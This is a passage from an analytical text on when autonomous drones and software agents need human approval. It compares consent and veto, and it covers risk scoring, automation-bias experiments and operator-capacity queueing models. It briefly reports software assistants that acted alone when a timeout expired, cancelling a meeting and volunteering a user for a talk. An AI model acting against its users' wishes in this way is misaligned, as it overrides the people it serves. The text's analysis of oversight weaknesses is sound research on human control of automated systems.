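A single value for L does not show whether anyone can undo the error. Suppose following the wrong truck loses 200 if nobody notices, following the right one gains 20, and asking loses 2. With the same error rates as before, asking prevents 7 in harm and loses about 3, so the drone should ask. Now suppose the operator reads the drone's report in time to call it back nine times out of ten, and calling it back loses 5. The expected loss from an error falls from 200 to 24.5, so asking prevents less than 1 in harm, and the drone should act without asking and then report.

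This depends on the operator reading the reports. If the operator reads only half of them in time, the expected loss from an error rises to about 100, and asking for approval is again the better choice. So an action is reversible only if someone is likely to notice the mistake in time to undo it.

Waiting for approval is riskier when the launcher is close to a tunnel, and at some point the drone may have to decide without an answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe studied this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), after a simple solution had failed in their own office at the University of Southern California. Each researcher there had a software assistant that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. If an early version had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Sometimes the user did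 not answer, and colleagues sat in a meeting room waiting for someone who was not coming.

The team then gave users five minutes to respond, after which the assistant decided for itself. This improved performance, but one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another volunteered its user for a talk he did not want to give. As with a timed veto, when the user did not respond, the decision was left to software that was not good enough to make it.

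In the theory that followed, the value of a decision is its expected quality minus the harm caused by waiting for it. The software also estimates how likely the person is to answer at each moment, because a user at a desk took five minutes on average and a user with a handheld device took an hour. Scerri and his co-authors show that the software should plan to take a decision back only if, at some point, the expected harm from waiting any longer exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own. The five-minute limit did well when the software's decisions were about as good as the person's, but very badly when the person's were ten times better.

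For the engagement, the operator's decision is worth about 345 more than the software's, while waiting can lose at most a launcher worth 100. No length of countdown justifies letting the drone attack by itself, so it should hold when time runs out. For the search leg, the operator's decision is worth only about 0.1 more, so almost any delay justifies going ahead without it. Scerri and his co-authors predicted that the software would also end up making most of their office decisions. That is plausible for meetings, but it would be wrong to apply the prediction to weapons.

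The software can also give the operator more time to answer. An assistant could postpone the meeting while it waited for its user, and a search drone could keep the launcher in view while the armed drone moved closer, so that the attack would take less time once approved. Extra time helps most when the operator is moderately likely to answer, because it is unnecessary if the operator is about to answer and useless if the operator is out of contact. Delays also add up. One assistant put off the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. A drone that keeps circling uses up its battery, and the software should take that into account when deciding whether to wait.

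The theory worked well in its own setting. The research group used the assistants for more than six months. In that time the assistants made many thousands of decisions about when to hand over control, and the researchers judged these decisions consistently sensible. However, the users were colleagues, and if a meeting was cancelled, they could complain and hold it the next day.

Sometimes the timing makes it harmful to ask an operator for approval. Inagaki (2003) notes in *Adaptive Automation* that if an engine catches fire during take-off, some airliners keep the fire bell silent until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet. The designers judged that the interruption would do more harm than the delay. Inagaki also discusses the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Its pilots began to climb as soon as they received a terrain warning, but forgot to retract the speed brake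 they had extended earlier. In his view, a mechanism that retracted the brake automatically could have prevented the crash. There was no time to ask the pilots, and they would almost certainly have approved, since hardly any pilot would want full thrust and the speed brake together.

### Estimated risk and actual risk

The designer can estimate p and L for a whole class of actions before the mission. For a particular action in flight, the estimates usually come from the software, which is the weakest point in the argument for matching approval to risk. Suppose the software mistakes a logging truck for a missile launcher and is so confident that it puts p at 0.001. It calculates that asking would prevent 7 in harm and cost 27, so it does not ask. If it is actually wrong about one in five such images, asking would have prevented 1,400. The mistake may also lower the software's estimate of L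 by leaving out any loggers in the cab. A system that asks only when it is unsure will therefore not ask about its most confident errors, where the operator's judgment is most needed.

Amy Pritchett, quoted in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, considers it a core design failure that most autonomous systems cannot detect their own limits and request help. The supervisor therefore has to watch for trouble, which people do badly.

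Some designs include uncertainty in the estimate. Bush and Wang (2017), in *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels*, describe ARCAL, a system developed at MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory, in which drones scout roads for a relief convoy after an earthquake. The system divides the map into squares and gives each one a range of probabilities that a vehicle could cross it. It uses these ranges to calculate the risk of a whole route, and may ask for human intervention if the risk could exceed a threshold set by the user. A square that no drone has surveyed has a wide range, which can lead the system to request intervention and also to send a drone for a closer look.

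Bush and Wang acknowledge that the true probability can't be known without a true map. Their method works well for roads nobody has seen, but less well for roads misclassified from camera images. It also treats the squares as independent. If shallow floodwater is misclassified as asphalt, the same error may therefore recur along the whole route without the estimate reflecting it. The part of ARCAL that would prompt the operator was still being built in 2017, and the article has no results on whether the prompts came at the right times.

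A single risk score can also hide one severe risk among several mild ones. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose scoring the actions of AI agents from 0 to 100, with a language model supplying many of the scores. In their sample thresholds, the system approves anything below 30 automatically and refers anything from 60 up to a human. The score is a weighted average over several kinds of risk. If an action scored the maximum on one of ten equally weighted kinds and a tenth of the maximum on the other nine, its total would be 19, and the system would approve it. AURA also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, which would reveal the problem, but the sample thresholds do not use that measure. For a drone, one intolerable risk should be enough to require the operator's approval, however safe the action is otherwise.

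The main alternative is to base the trigger on the class of action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building AI agents, recommends approval for every irreversible action, such as sending an email, and generally not for reversible ones, such as reading a file. The advantage for a drone is that the trigger does not depend on interpreting the scene correctly, since even software that has misidentified the truck can hardly be wrong about whether it is about to open the bomb release.

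Class rules work only if an action's class depends on the command and not on how the software identifies a target, as it does with a "trucks only" limit. They are also crude, because they require the same approval for a bomb dropped on an empty practice range as for one near a village, and each unnecessary request takes the operator's attention from the necessary ones.

The evidence that adaptive triggers can do better comes mostly from robots that need help rather than permission. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a policy, trained on past data, that decides when to alert the operator based on the surroundings, the robot's abilities and how useful human intervention had been. In simulation and in a user study, robots with this policy explored more effectively and made more progress per alert than robots with a threshold-based policy, and their operators had less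 work. These results support learning when to ask a person to free a stuck robot. In that situation, though, a missed request only means some lost exploration, and the robot's lack of progress is easy to see, whereas a drone about to attack the wrong truck appears to be progressing well.

Recent errors are a more promising signal because they do not depend on the software's confidence. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) examined records of AI agents at work, including 163 coding-agent sessions. They found that models that accounted for earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that did not. For example, an agent that has misread a test may edit the wrong file and then be misled by the result. Their analysis was exploratory and included no drones, but drones could plausibly behave the same way, for example if one wrong position makes several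 later matches wrong. An operator who has just rejected two false launchers should assume that p for the third is well above 0.05, and the system could temporarily switch from veto to consent. This requires someone to notice the first errors. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees them promptly, and acknowledge that delays could let errors build up.

Errors can also spread across the fleet, since all five drones probably use the same recognition software. Srivastava and Sah discuss the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update made its system send bad orders faster than people could stop them. They calculate that better oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, but they assume a 15 per cent chance that the failure turns into harm. The more useful lesson for drones is that L should cover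 everything the software may do before someone stops it. If the software mistakes every logging truck for a launcher, requiring consent for each attack gives the operator a chance to notice the error after the first request, whereas a veto may give no such chance to an operator who is busy throughout.

Taken together, these arguments favour using the class of action to set the minimum form of approval, and using the software's estimates only to add requests. A drone must then request approval before attacking even if its software is 99.9 per cent confident of the target, and it may request approval for a search leg when confidence is low, although none is required. This rule produces some requests that a perfectly informed system would not have made. Those extra requests seem justified for weapons but probably not for camera angles.

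### Approval as a duty

Expected loss does not account for aversion to extreme outcomes. A 5 per cent chance of losing 100 has the same expected loss as a 0.05 per cent chance of losing 10,000, yet many commanders would want an action with the second risk to require their approval, but not one with the first. Paté-Cornell, in a 2025 paper on quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution, calls the product of probability and consequence insufficient for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. Increasing L for the worst outcomes can add this weight to the calculation.

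Duties are harder to fit into this rule. Suppose the software improves until it is wrong in only one attack in a thousand. Asking the operator now prevents 7 in harm and costs 27, so the rule would no longer require approval. But if the law or the rules of engagement require a human to approve each attack, the software must still ask, just as a surgeon must obtain a patient's consent even when the patient is almost certain to agree. Srivastava's method likewise does not let anyone violate a categorical prohibition to gain a benefit, and it does not add harms that have no numerical value to those that do.

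Scerri and his co-authors needed something similar in their office, where some users wanted certain decisions always to come to them, whatever the software calculated. The team added "safety constraints", which let a user forbid an assistant from taking a particular action or require it to take one. The assistant then looked for the best plan within those limits.

A serious objection to treating approval as a duty is that, if the software is better than the operator, insisting on approval lets more launchers escape and their missiles kill more people. It would be hard to tell the families of the dead that a procedure mattered more. One reply is that the operator may notice something the software has no category for, such as a driver climbing out with his hands up. But that is a claim about m and p, and better software could weaken it. A stronger reply is that supervisors, as Pritchett says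 of them in general, cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome, and a person can hardly be answerable for a killing they had no chance to refuse.

Lower error rates will probably not settle the disagreement over when operator approval is needed, because the answer depends on what approval is for. If its only purpose is to catch mistakes, it should be dropped once it catches too few to justify the effort. But if a person is supposed to make the decision, approval is still needed when the software is accurate, and the operator must look at the action before approving it.

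## Experiments comparing consent with veto

The calculations above used invented figures for how often an operator misses an error and how often a countdown runs out unseen. Experiments can measure both, but few have compared forms of approval with one person controlling several drones, and their results do not agree.

### The first comparisons

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published an experiment in which one person searched for targets with up to four simulated drones. They compared manual control, consent and veto, and varied how reliable the software's advice was. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, report that consent had clear performance advantages over the other two. According to Cummings and Mitchell, it also gave operators the best awareness of the situation. But Ruff and four colleagues found no such difference when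 they returned to the question in 2004.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), a study of drone surveillance, offers an explanation for the 2002 result. Manual control probably left operators with too much to do, while a veto left them not involved enough to notice when they needed to step in. This is plausible, but it should have applied in 2004 as well. The advantage appeared in 2002 and vanished in 2004, in experiments by largely the same researchers, so it probably depends on details such as the workload, the screen layout or how often the software is wrong.

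Cummings and Mitchell criticized both experiments, among others, for giving all the control loops the same level of automation. But a US Air Force study summarized by Porat and colleagues found that operators did better when closely linked tasks had the same level.

### A simulated strike with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment varied only the help that operators received with the mission. The 12 participants, ten men and two women aged 20 to 42, were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel. Each supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, they flew two 30-minute sessions in a simulation that ran about four times faster than a real strike. One session had seven unexpected events, such as a new target or a fault that sent a drone home. The other had 13, some in clusters within a minute.

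Three participants used each of four versions of the software:

| Version | Approximate level | Help with the schedule | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of targets and times | The operator |
| Passive | 2 | A coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | 4 | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggested changes | The operator |
| Super-active | 6 | The timeline | The software, unless the operator vetoed it |

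In the super-active version, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, and the operator could use it to stop the action. The software checked only that the drone was at its assigned target, armed and within the permitted time. The operator had to judge whether the target should still be attacked.

The performance score rewarded destroying the right targets and photographing the damage, and penalized hitting the wrong targets, flying through threats and returning late. The number of unexpected events had a clear effect on the score (p = 0.001), but the effect of the software version was only marginal (p = 0.076). If the version made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large in about one experiment in 13. The gap came mainly from the active group, which scored lower than the others in the busy session.

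That group could ask for a later attack time, and the software highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once. The advice was not wrong, but it drew operators' attention away from drones that needed them immediately. They kept trying to even out the workload across the whole schedule, including problems 15 minutes away that might never occur.

#### Wrong targets

During each session, headquarters cancelled some of the targets. A longer report on the same experiment, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan's *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005), explains that each cancellation appeared as a red message in the chat window, with a sound. An operator who missed the message or forgot it could still destroy the target, or let the software destroy it. Operators nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busy session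 and two in the quiet one.

The 12 participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy session and one in the quiet session, a significant difference (p = 0.034). That is about one mistake for every five opportunities in the busy session and one for every 24 in the quiet one. These rates are approximate because an operator who never got a drone to the cancelled target had no opportunity to hit it.

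The veto and manual groups made more of these errors than the passive and active groups, but the differences were far from significant. Mitchell and colleagues report p = 0.878, so chance alone would usually produce differences at least as large. The four groups made only eight errors in total, and one participant's poor performance could account for the whole pattern.

Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless attributed the veto group's errors to complacency. These operators seemed to understand the current situation better than the other operators did, yet they let the software fire without checking the updated orders. It is unclear how their understanding was measured. The article says it was measured by the accuracy of answers to questions in the chat window, but Mitchell and colleagues say they dropped that measure as inconsistent and used an observer's ratings instead. Both accounts give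 the same p-values, so the result probably comes from the ratings.

Results in the longer report complicate the complacency explanation. Operators in the veto group correctly cancelled an arming or firing 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of these. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Counting only uses of the veto box would therefore underestimate how often operators stepped in. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators thought of routes as their own job and of firing as the computer's. If so, people may supervise an automated action better when they also work on the plan that leads to it.

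The manual group had no automation to be complacent about, so its behavior needs a different explanation. Mitchell and colleagues propose that these operators coped by scanning the displays in a fixed pattern, which became so automatic that they fired from habit. The operators may also have been too busy, because the cancellation usually arrived shortly before the attack was due.

#### Reconnaissance and weapons

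Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto can improve overall performance but "may not be a feasible option" where a wrong automated action, such as releasing a weapon, would have severe consequences. They suggest that more automation may suit reconnaissance and other missions without such high-risk events.

The longer report's opening summary uses stronger language. It says the veto version performed best on several measures but had "a greater number of catastrophic events", in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. The report later says that these targets had been removed from the orders, that the manual group hit the most of them, and that the versions did not differ significantly. Someone who read only the summary would probably conclude that the experiment had shown the veto to be unusually dangerous.

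The experiment did not show that, and it provides little evidence about consent. The active version is the closest to consent, and Mitchell and colleagues compare it with the consent condition in Ruff's study. But it only recommended changes to the schedule and did not propose firing for the operator to approve. In all three versions without a veto, the operators armed and fired the weapons themselves, so for weapon release the experiment compared direct command with veto. The groups under direct command had both the best and the worst results on wrong targets. The experiment did not test reconnaissance missions.

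The distinction between weapons and reconnaissance is still reasonable, but it rests on the argument that more serious errors justify asking for approval more often, and an experiment with 12 people adds very little support for that. The experiment better supports the conclusion that a rushed operator is a poor safeguard under any form of control. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that their participants were not experts and that more training could change the results significantly. They proposed looking for a way to keep the veto version's advantages for routine tasks while using some other arrangement for critical events.

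### Surveillance with four drones

*Teammates Instead of Tools* tested consent more directly, though without weapons. Its participants supervised four drones that photographed soldiers along several desert routes. They had to classify each soldier as friendly, neutral or enemy, and then choose a route without enemies for a supply convoy. Each person flew four five-minute missions, one under each arrangement, in varying order.

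The drones found targets in every mission, and the conditions differed in who labelled them. In the manual condition, the operator chose the label. Under advice, the software suggested a label and the operator had to select it. Under consent, the software filled in the label and the operator confirmed or changed it. In the condition called "veto", the software filed the label itself, and the operator could open the file afterwards and correct it. There was no countdown before filing, so the software was actually acting and then reporting, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

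*Teammates Instead of Tools* gives these averages for the 41 participants in the analysis:

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | "Veto" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Wrong convoy routes chosen | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto both beat manual control and advice on accuracy, workload and stress, and did not differ significantly from each other. On those measures alone, a designer could let the software file its own labels unless the operator vetoes them.

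The results were different for the software's mistakes. The software was about 92 per cent reliable. In each mission it missed two targets and, where it did the labelling, got two labels wrong. Operators left more wrong labels uncorrected as the automation increased, and left the most under "veto". They also found the fewest missed targets under "veto". The article gives no significance tests for these differences, and there were too few wrong routes to support a firm conclusion. Still, the pattern is consistent with people checking less once a task appears to be finished.

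This is hard to see in the overall score because most of the software's labels were right. By the article's figures, the software on its own would have found and correctly labelled 22 of 26 targets, or about 85 per cent, which is as good as people managed when they did all the labelling. Consent raised the score by about four points, a net gain of roughly one target per mission, although there were four software errors to fix. The approval step therefore helped, but it probably left most of the errors uncorrected.

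Two features of the study may have affected the comparison. The wording changed with the level. Under advice a drone "thinks" a soldier is an enemy, while under consent it has "marked" him as one. The researchers treated taking photographs by hand as a sign of distrust, and people did this most under advice, possibly because of the more tentative verb. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of hand-taken photographs were far from the average. This could matter for a study of checking, because very distrustful operators might have been the best at catching errors.

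The article suggests that the system should need the operator's consent to act in surveillance tasks and should only give advice on missile strikes. Cummings and Mitchell also want more human control over strikes, but would accept more automation for reconnaissance than consent allows. The convoy example shows why surveillance is hard to classify. Mislabelling a soldier does no immediate harm, and anyone can correct the label, but if nobody does, the convoy may be sent past an enemy position. Automatic labelling is low-risk only if someone checks the labels before using them for a decision such as the convoy's route.

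### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without looking for evidence against it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert. Requiring consent addresses only the first error, because an operator cannot refuse a proposal that the software never makes.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured the first kind in two experiments with simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded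 them that mistakes could kill children.

The robot's opinion was random. It had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they received no feedback on who was right. When it disagreed, they changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 per cent of the time in the second (423 participants). When it agreed, they almost never changed. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for initial answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0 per cent to below chance, at 41.3 per cent.

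The robot had the same influence whether it stood in the room or appeared on a screen, and a more humanlike manner increased that influence only slightly. Participants' own uncertainty mattered more. In the first experiment, those who gave way to the robot had earlier rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who held firm. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they did not treat the two mistakes as equal.

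Changing an uncertain answer is sensible if the adviser is better at the task, but participants were wrong to believe that the robot was. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although nothing they had seen justified the difference. A drone operator whose software has been right all week has better reason to trust it, which would make its next error harder to catch.

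Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military targeting, and they recommend repeating the work with military and police personnel. The task also left people nothing to check once the symbol had disappeared, so they could compare the robot's assessment only with a faint memory. The results therefore apply best to an operator who has a poor image and the software's identification of what it shows.

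#### When people can check

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from visible evidence, the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had ten or seven seconds for each aircraft. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

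Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. That figure includes good corrections, and it is a share of all answers, including those the adviser agreed with, so it does not measure how often they wrongly accepted advice. Because the advice was right half the time, it would contradict half of all first answers whatever people's skill, so participants may have given way in as many as 46 per cent of disagreements. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 right out of five, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by taking advice.

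People who knew a little about AI relied on its advice the most. In the researchers' model, the probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A short familiarization course could therefore make operators too ready to trust the AI, more so than no course, although the survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

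In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. The main analysis covered only the easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against a guide. Across these trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

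| Study and group | Could people check the advice? | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | No | Changing an answer when random advice disagreed | 58.3% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, second experiment | No | The same | 67.3% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Yes | Switching to a wrong answer, when the advice was wrong | 18.2% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Yes | The same | 8.3% |

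The cadets' result is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think that military and AI training may have helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also volunteered for a small course credit and answered three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more common. They were much better at the task, too, getting 77 per cent right in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill.

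Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust was more common than overtrust. The figure is doubtful because they counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and their totals are about as large as the number of all easier trials with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If those trials were counted, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept the answer after the AI agreed would be recorded as rejecting good advice. People do sometimes reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, where by their account the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft.

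A low rate of switching also makes an approval step look more effective than it would be, because an operator may independently make the same mistake as the software. During practice, the cadets misidentified 23 per cent of aircraft. If they did the same in the main task, they would already have agreed with the wrong advice in about 23 per cent of cases and switched to it in another 8 per cent. They would therefore accept roughly 31 per cent of the software's errors, and the public would accept about 66 per cent. These estimates are crude, but they measure what matters for approval. The cadets' figure is close to the 30 per cent assumed earlier for the operator of the armed drone, and at that rate keeping the drone away was better than asking the operator for approval.

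#### Advice from people

The cadets at West Point were about as likely to change an answer for a human analyst as for an AI. The adviser's credentials had more effect, and cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but an optimistic test report could lead operators to check the advice less carefully.

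Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, also found that people responded similarly to human and robot advisers, this time after a much longer acquaintance. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with an assistant in command exercises, 41 with a robot and 21 with a person. They then faced a dilemma in which they had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. When the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the cadets with a robot and 10 of those with a person changed their answer, just under half of each group. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

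The cadets' changed answers were not errors, because the dilemma had no correct answer. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers simply because someone asked again. But the cadets' readiness to move in both directions suggests that the order of arguments matters. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations together. On an approval screen, that would mean showing the signs that the truck may be a logging truck beside the signs that it is a launcher. A second officer who only passes on the software's recommendation would probably add little protection.

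### Whether a required approval is a real check

None of these experiments compared consent with a timed veto for releasing a weapon while the software made known mistakes. The case for consent therefore rests mainly on requests that the operator does not see. By definition, the software does not act on these requests under consent, but under a timed veto it acts when the time runs out. For requests that the operator does see, the evidence for consent is Ruff's 2002 result, which the follow-up did not reproduce, and the higher rate of corrected labels in the surveillance study.

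The differences between tasks look larger than the differences between forms of approval. People usually deferred to a random adviser when they had nothing to check its advice against, but cadets seldom deferred when they could compare an aircraft with a guide. The measures and participants differ too much to say how much of that gap comes from the evidence available and how much from skill. Still, it would be unwise to assume that operators will catch errors just because the software has to wait for their answer.

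In the experiments on advice, participants also gave their own answer before hearing the machine's. An operator under consent usually sees the software's label first, as in the surveillance study, where the label was already filled in. Seeing it first probably makes agreeing even easier, though none of these studies tested this. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring time to think before the AI's recommendation appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, although the task was planning healthy meals.

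For the attack run over the valley, the ground station could show the operator the unlabeled video, ask what the vehicle is, and only then reveal that the software has classified it as a launcher. If the operator's answer differed, the attack would be held until someone had looked again. This would take longer than pressing "approve", and it would help only if the picture were good enough to tell a launcher from a logging truck. Otherwise, the operator would be in much the same position as Holbrook's participants, and the approval would mostly reflect the software's confidence.

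## How many approvals one operator can handle

Asking the operator to identify a vehicle before showing the software's answer slows each approval and delays the other drones. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that people can switch quickly between tasks but can solve only one complex problem at a time. An operator trying to identify a vehicle under trees cannot also judge whether another drone should leave its search area, so the second request has to wait.

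### Fan-out

Neglect time is how long a drone can go without the operator before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. Together they give the fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can supervise effectively:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone performs well alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. In that time the operator could attend to nine other drones for 30 seconds each, so the fan-out is 10. Researchers first proposed the formula for ground robots. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for controlling drone fleets, still describes fan-out as the way to estimate how many drones one person can control.

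An operator could reach 10 only if the drones took perfect turns and the operator noticed each need at once. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because it is in a queue behind another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. After turning to it, the operator also needs time to recall what it was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell include this delay in interaction time because they could not measure it separately. Their software recorded which drone an operator was working on, but not when the operator had understood its situation.

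They measured the other delays in their simulated strike with four drones. Interactions averaged 82 seconds, waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, and waits for the operator to notice a problem averaged 264 seconds. The simulation ran faster than a real strike, so the proportions are more useful than the seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the quiet session and 72 per cent in the busy one.

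Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity in the busy session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the version of the software. The drop was smallest with the version that armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it, but operators using that version still had to notice when something was wrong.

Only three people used each version, so these percentages are rough. The measure of unnoticed problems counted any time when a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, so it could include time when the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about it. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit on the number of vehicles a person could control, rather than a prediction of that number.

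### A queue of requests

Fan-out uses averages, but requests do not arrive at even intervals. The simplest queueing model that allows for this is called M/M/1. Requests arrive at random, the time needed for each one varies randomly around an average, and one person answers them in order. Suppose each drone asks for approval once every five minutes on average, and a review takes 30 seconds on average. Each drone then adds 10 per cent to the operator's load, which is the share of time spent on reviews. The mean wait before a review begins is

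30 seconds × load / (1 − load)

and the share of requests that wait longer than *t* seconds is

load × e^(−(1 − load)t/30)

The last row of this table shows what happens if 80 per cent of the requests no longer need approval.

| Drones | Load | Mean wait | Review not begun within 30 s | Review not finished within 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 13 s | 15% | 50% |
| 6 | 60% | 45 s | 40% | 67% |
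| 9 | 90% | 270 s | 81% | 90% |
| 9, with 80% fewer requests | 18% | 7 s | 8% | 44% |

Going from six drones to nine increases the number of requests by half but makes the wait six times as long, because the operator has less free time to clear a backlog. That free time falls from 40 per cent to 10 per cent.

The queue also complicates the second fan-out formula, because the waiting time depends on the number of drones. Six drones produce a wait of 45 seconds and a fan-out of 4.6, while five produce a wait of 30 seconds and a fan-out of 5.5. The number of drones and the fan-out match at a little over five, about half the original estimate of 10. The formula still counts the time a drone waits in the queue as lost to the operator, who is using it to help another drone, so the result is better understood as a limit on how late help may come.

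#### A 30-second veto

Suppose the software gives the operator 30 seconds to veto each action, and opening a request pauses its countdown. With six drones, 40 per cent of the countdowns end before the operator opens the request. The same share gave an expected loss from errors of 290 in the earlier armed-drone example. With nine drones, the share rises to 81 per cent and the loss to about 435, not far below the 500 expected without approval. Removing 80 per cent of the requests reduces the loss to about 178, close to the 150 expected under consent.

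If opening a request does not pause the countdown, the operator also has to finish the review before time runs out. In this model 37 per cent of reviews take longer than the 30-second countdown, so an operator would miss that share even with an empty queue. At 18 per cent load they would miss 44 per cent. A two-minute countdown would reduce that to about 4 per cent, if the action can wait that long.

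#### What the model leaves out

Real requests tend to come in clusters, since one storm or convoy can trigger requests from several drones at once. The model also leaves out the operator's other work, fatigue and the delay in switching between drones. All of these factors would make real waits longer.

Other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the mean wait would be half as long. A drone waiting for an answer may not send another request, and requests can leave the queue when their countdowns expire. The 270 seconds is also a long-run average, and a short mission that began with an empty queue would probably not reach it. The exact figures therefore matter less than the steep rise in waiting as the operator runs out of spare time.

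Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that operators spend as much time on each review when the queue is long. An operator with nine drones could cut reviews to 10 seconds, which would reduce the load to 30 per cent and the mean wait to about 4 seconds. The queue would be short, but the operator might simply be accepting what the software proposed, which is the automation bias described earlier. A commander who checks only how quickly operators answer could mistake this for good performance.

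### Replanning prompts

A series of experiments varied how often software asked the operator to consider a new plan. Participants used unmanned vehicles to find, track and destroy targets. The vehicles could divide the work among themselves, but the operator had to approve each new overall plan and each weapon launch. Until the operator approved a new plan, the vehicles followed the previous one. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning could cause high workload and worsen the whole system's performance.

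In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues prompted 31 people every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The main analysis covers only the nine who consistently followed the prompts. They searched less area and found fewer targets with prompts every 30 seconds than every 120 seconds, while the results at 45 and 120 seconds did not differ significantly. They were busy only 44 per cent of the time on average, and earlier studies had found that performance drops above 70 per cent. So if the prompts did harm, it was probably by interrupting people rather than overloading them.

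The evidence for that harm is fairly weak. The difference between 30 and 120 seconds was significant, but the overall test across all three intervals was not, for either area searched (p = 0.171) or targets found (p = 0.628). Longer intervals between plans also gave the vehicles more spare time, which they used to search. In a separate set of trials, one person accepted every plan without considering it, usually in under half a second, and the area searched still rose as the interval grew. Some of the improvement at 120 seconds may therefore have been unrelated to the operator's attention.

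Those trials also compare real approval with nominal approval. The nine participants changed about a third of the plans and found up to 50 per cent more targets than the person who accepted everything, but they did not destroy more hostile targets. Human judgment evidently helped in deciding where to look, but did not improve on the software's positioning of the armed drone. Reviewing plans does not explain the whole gain, though, because the nine had performed better than the other 22 participants and could add their own searches, which the person who accepted everything never did.

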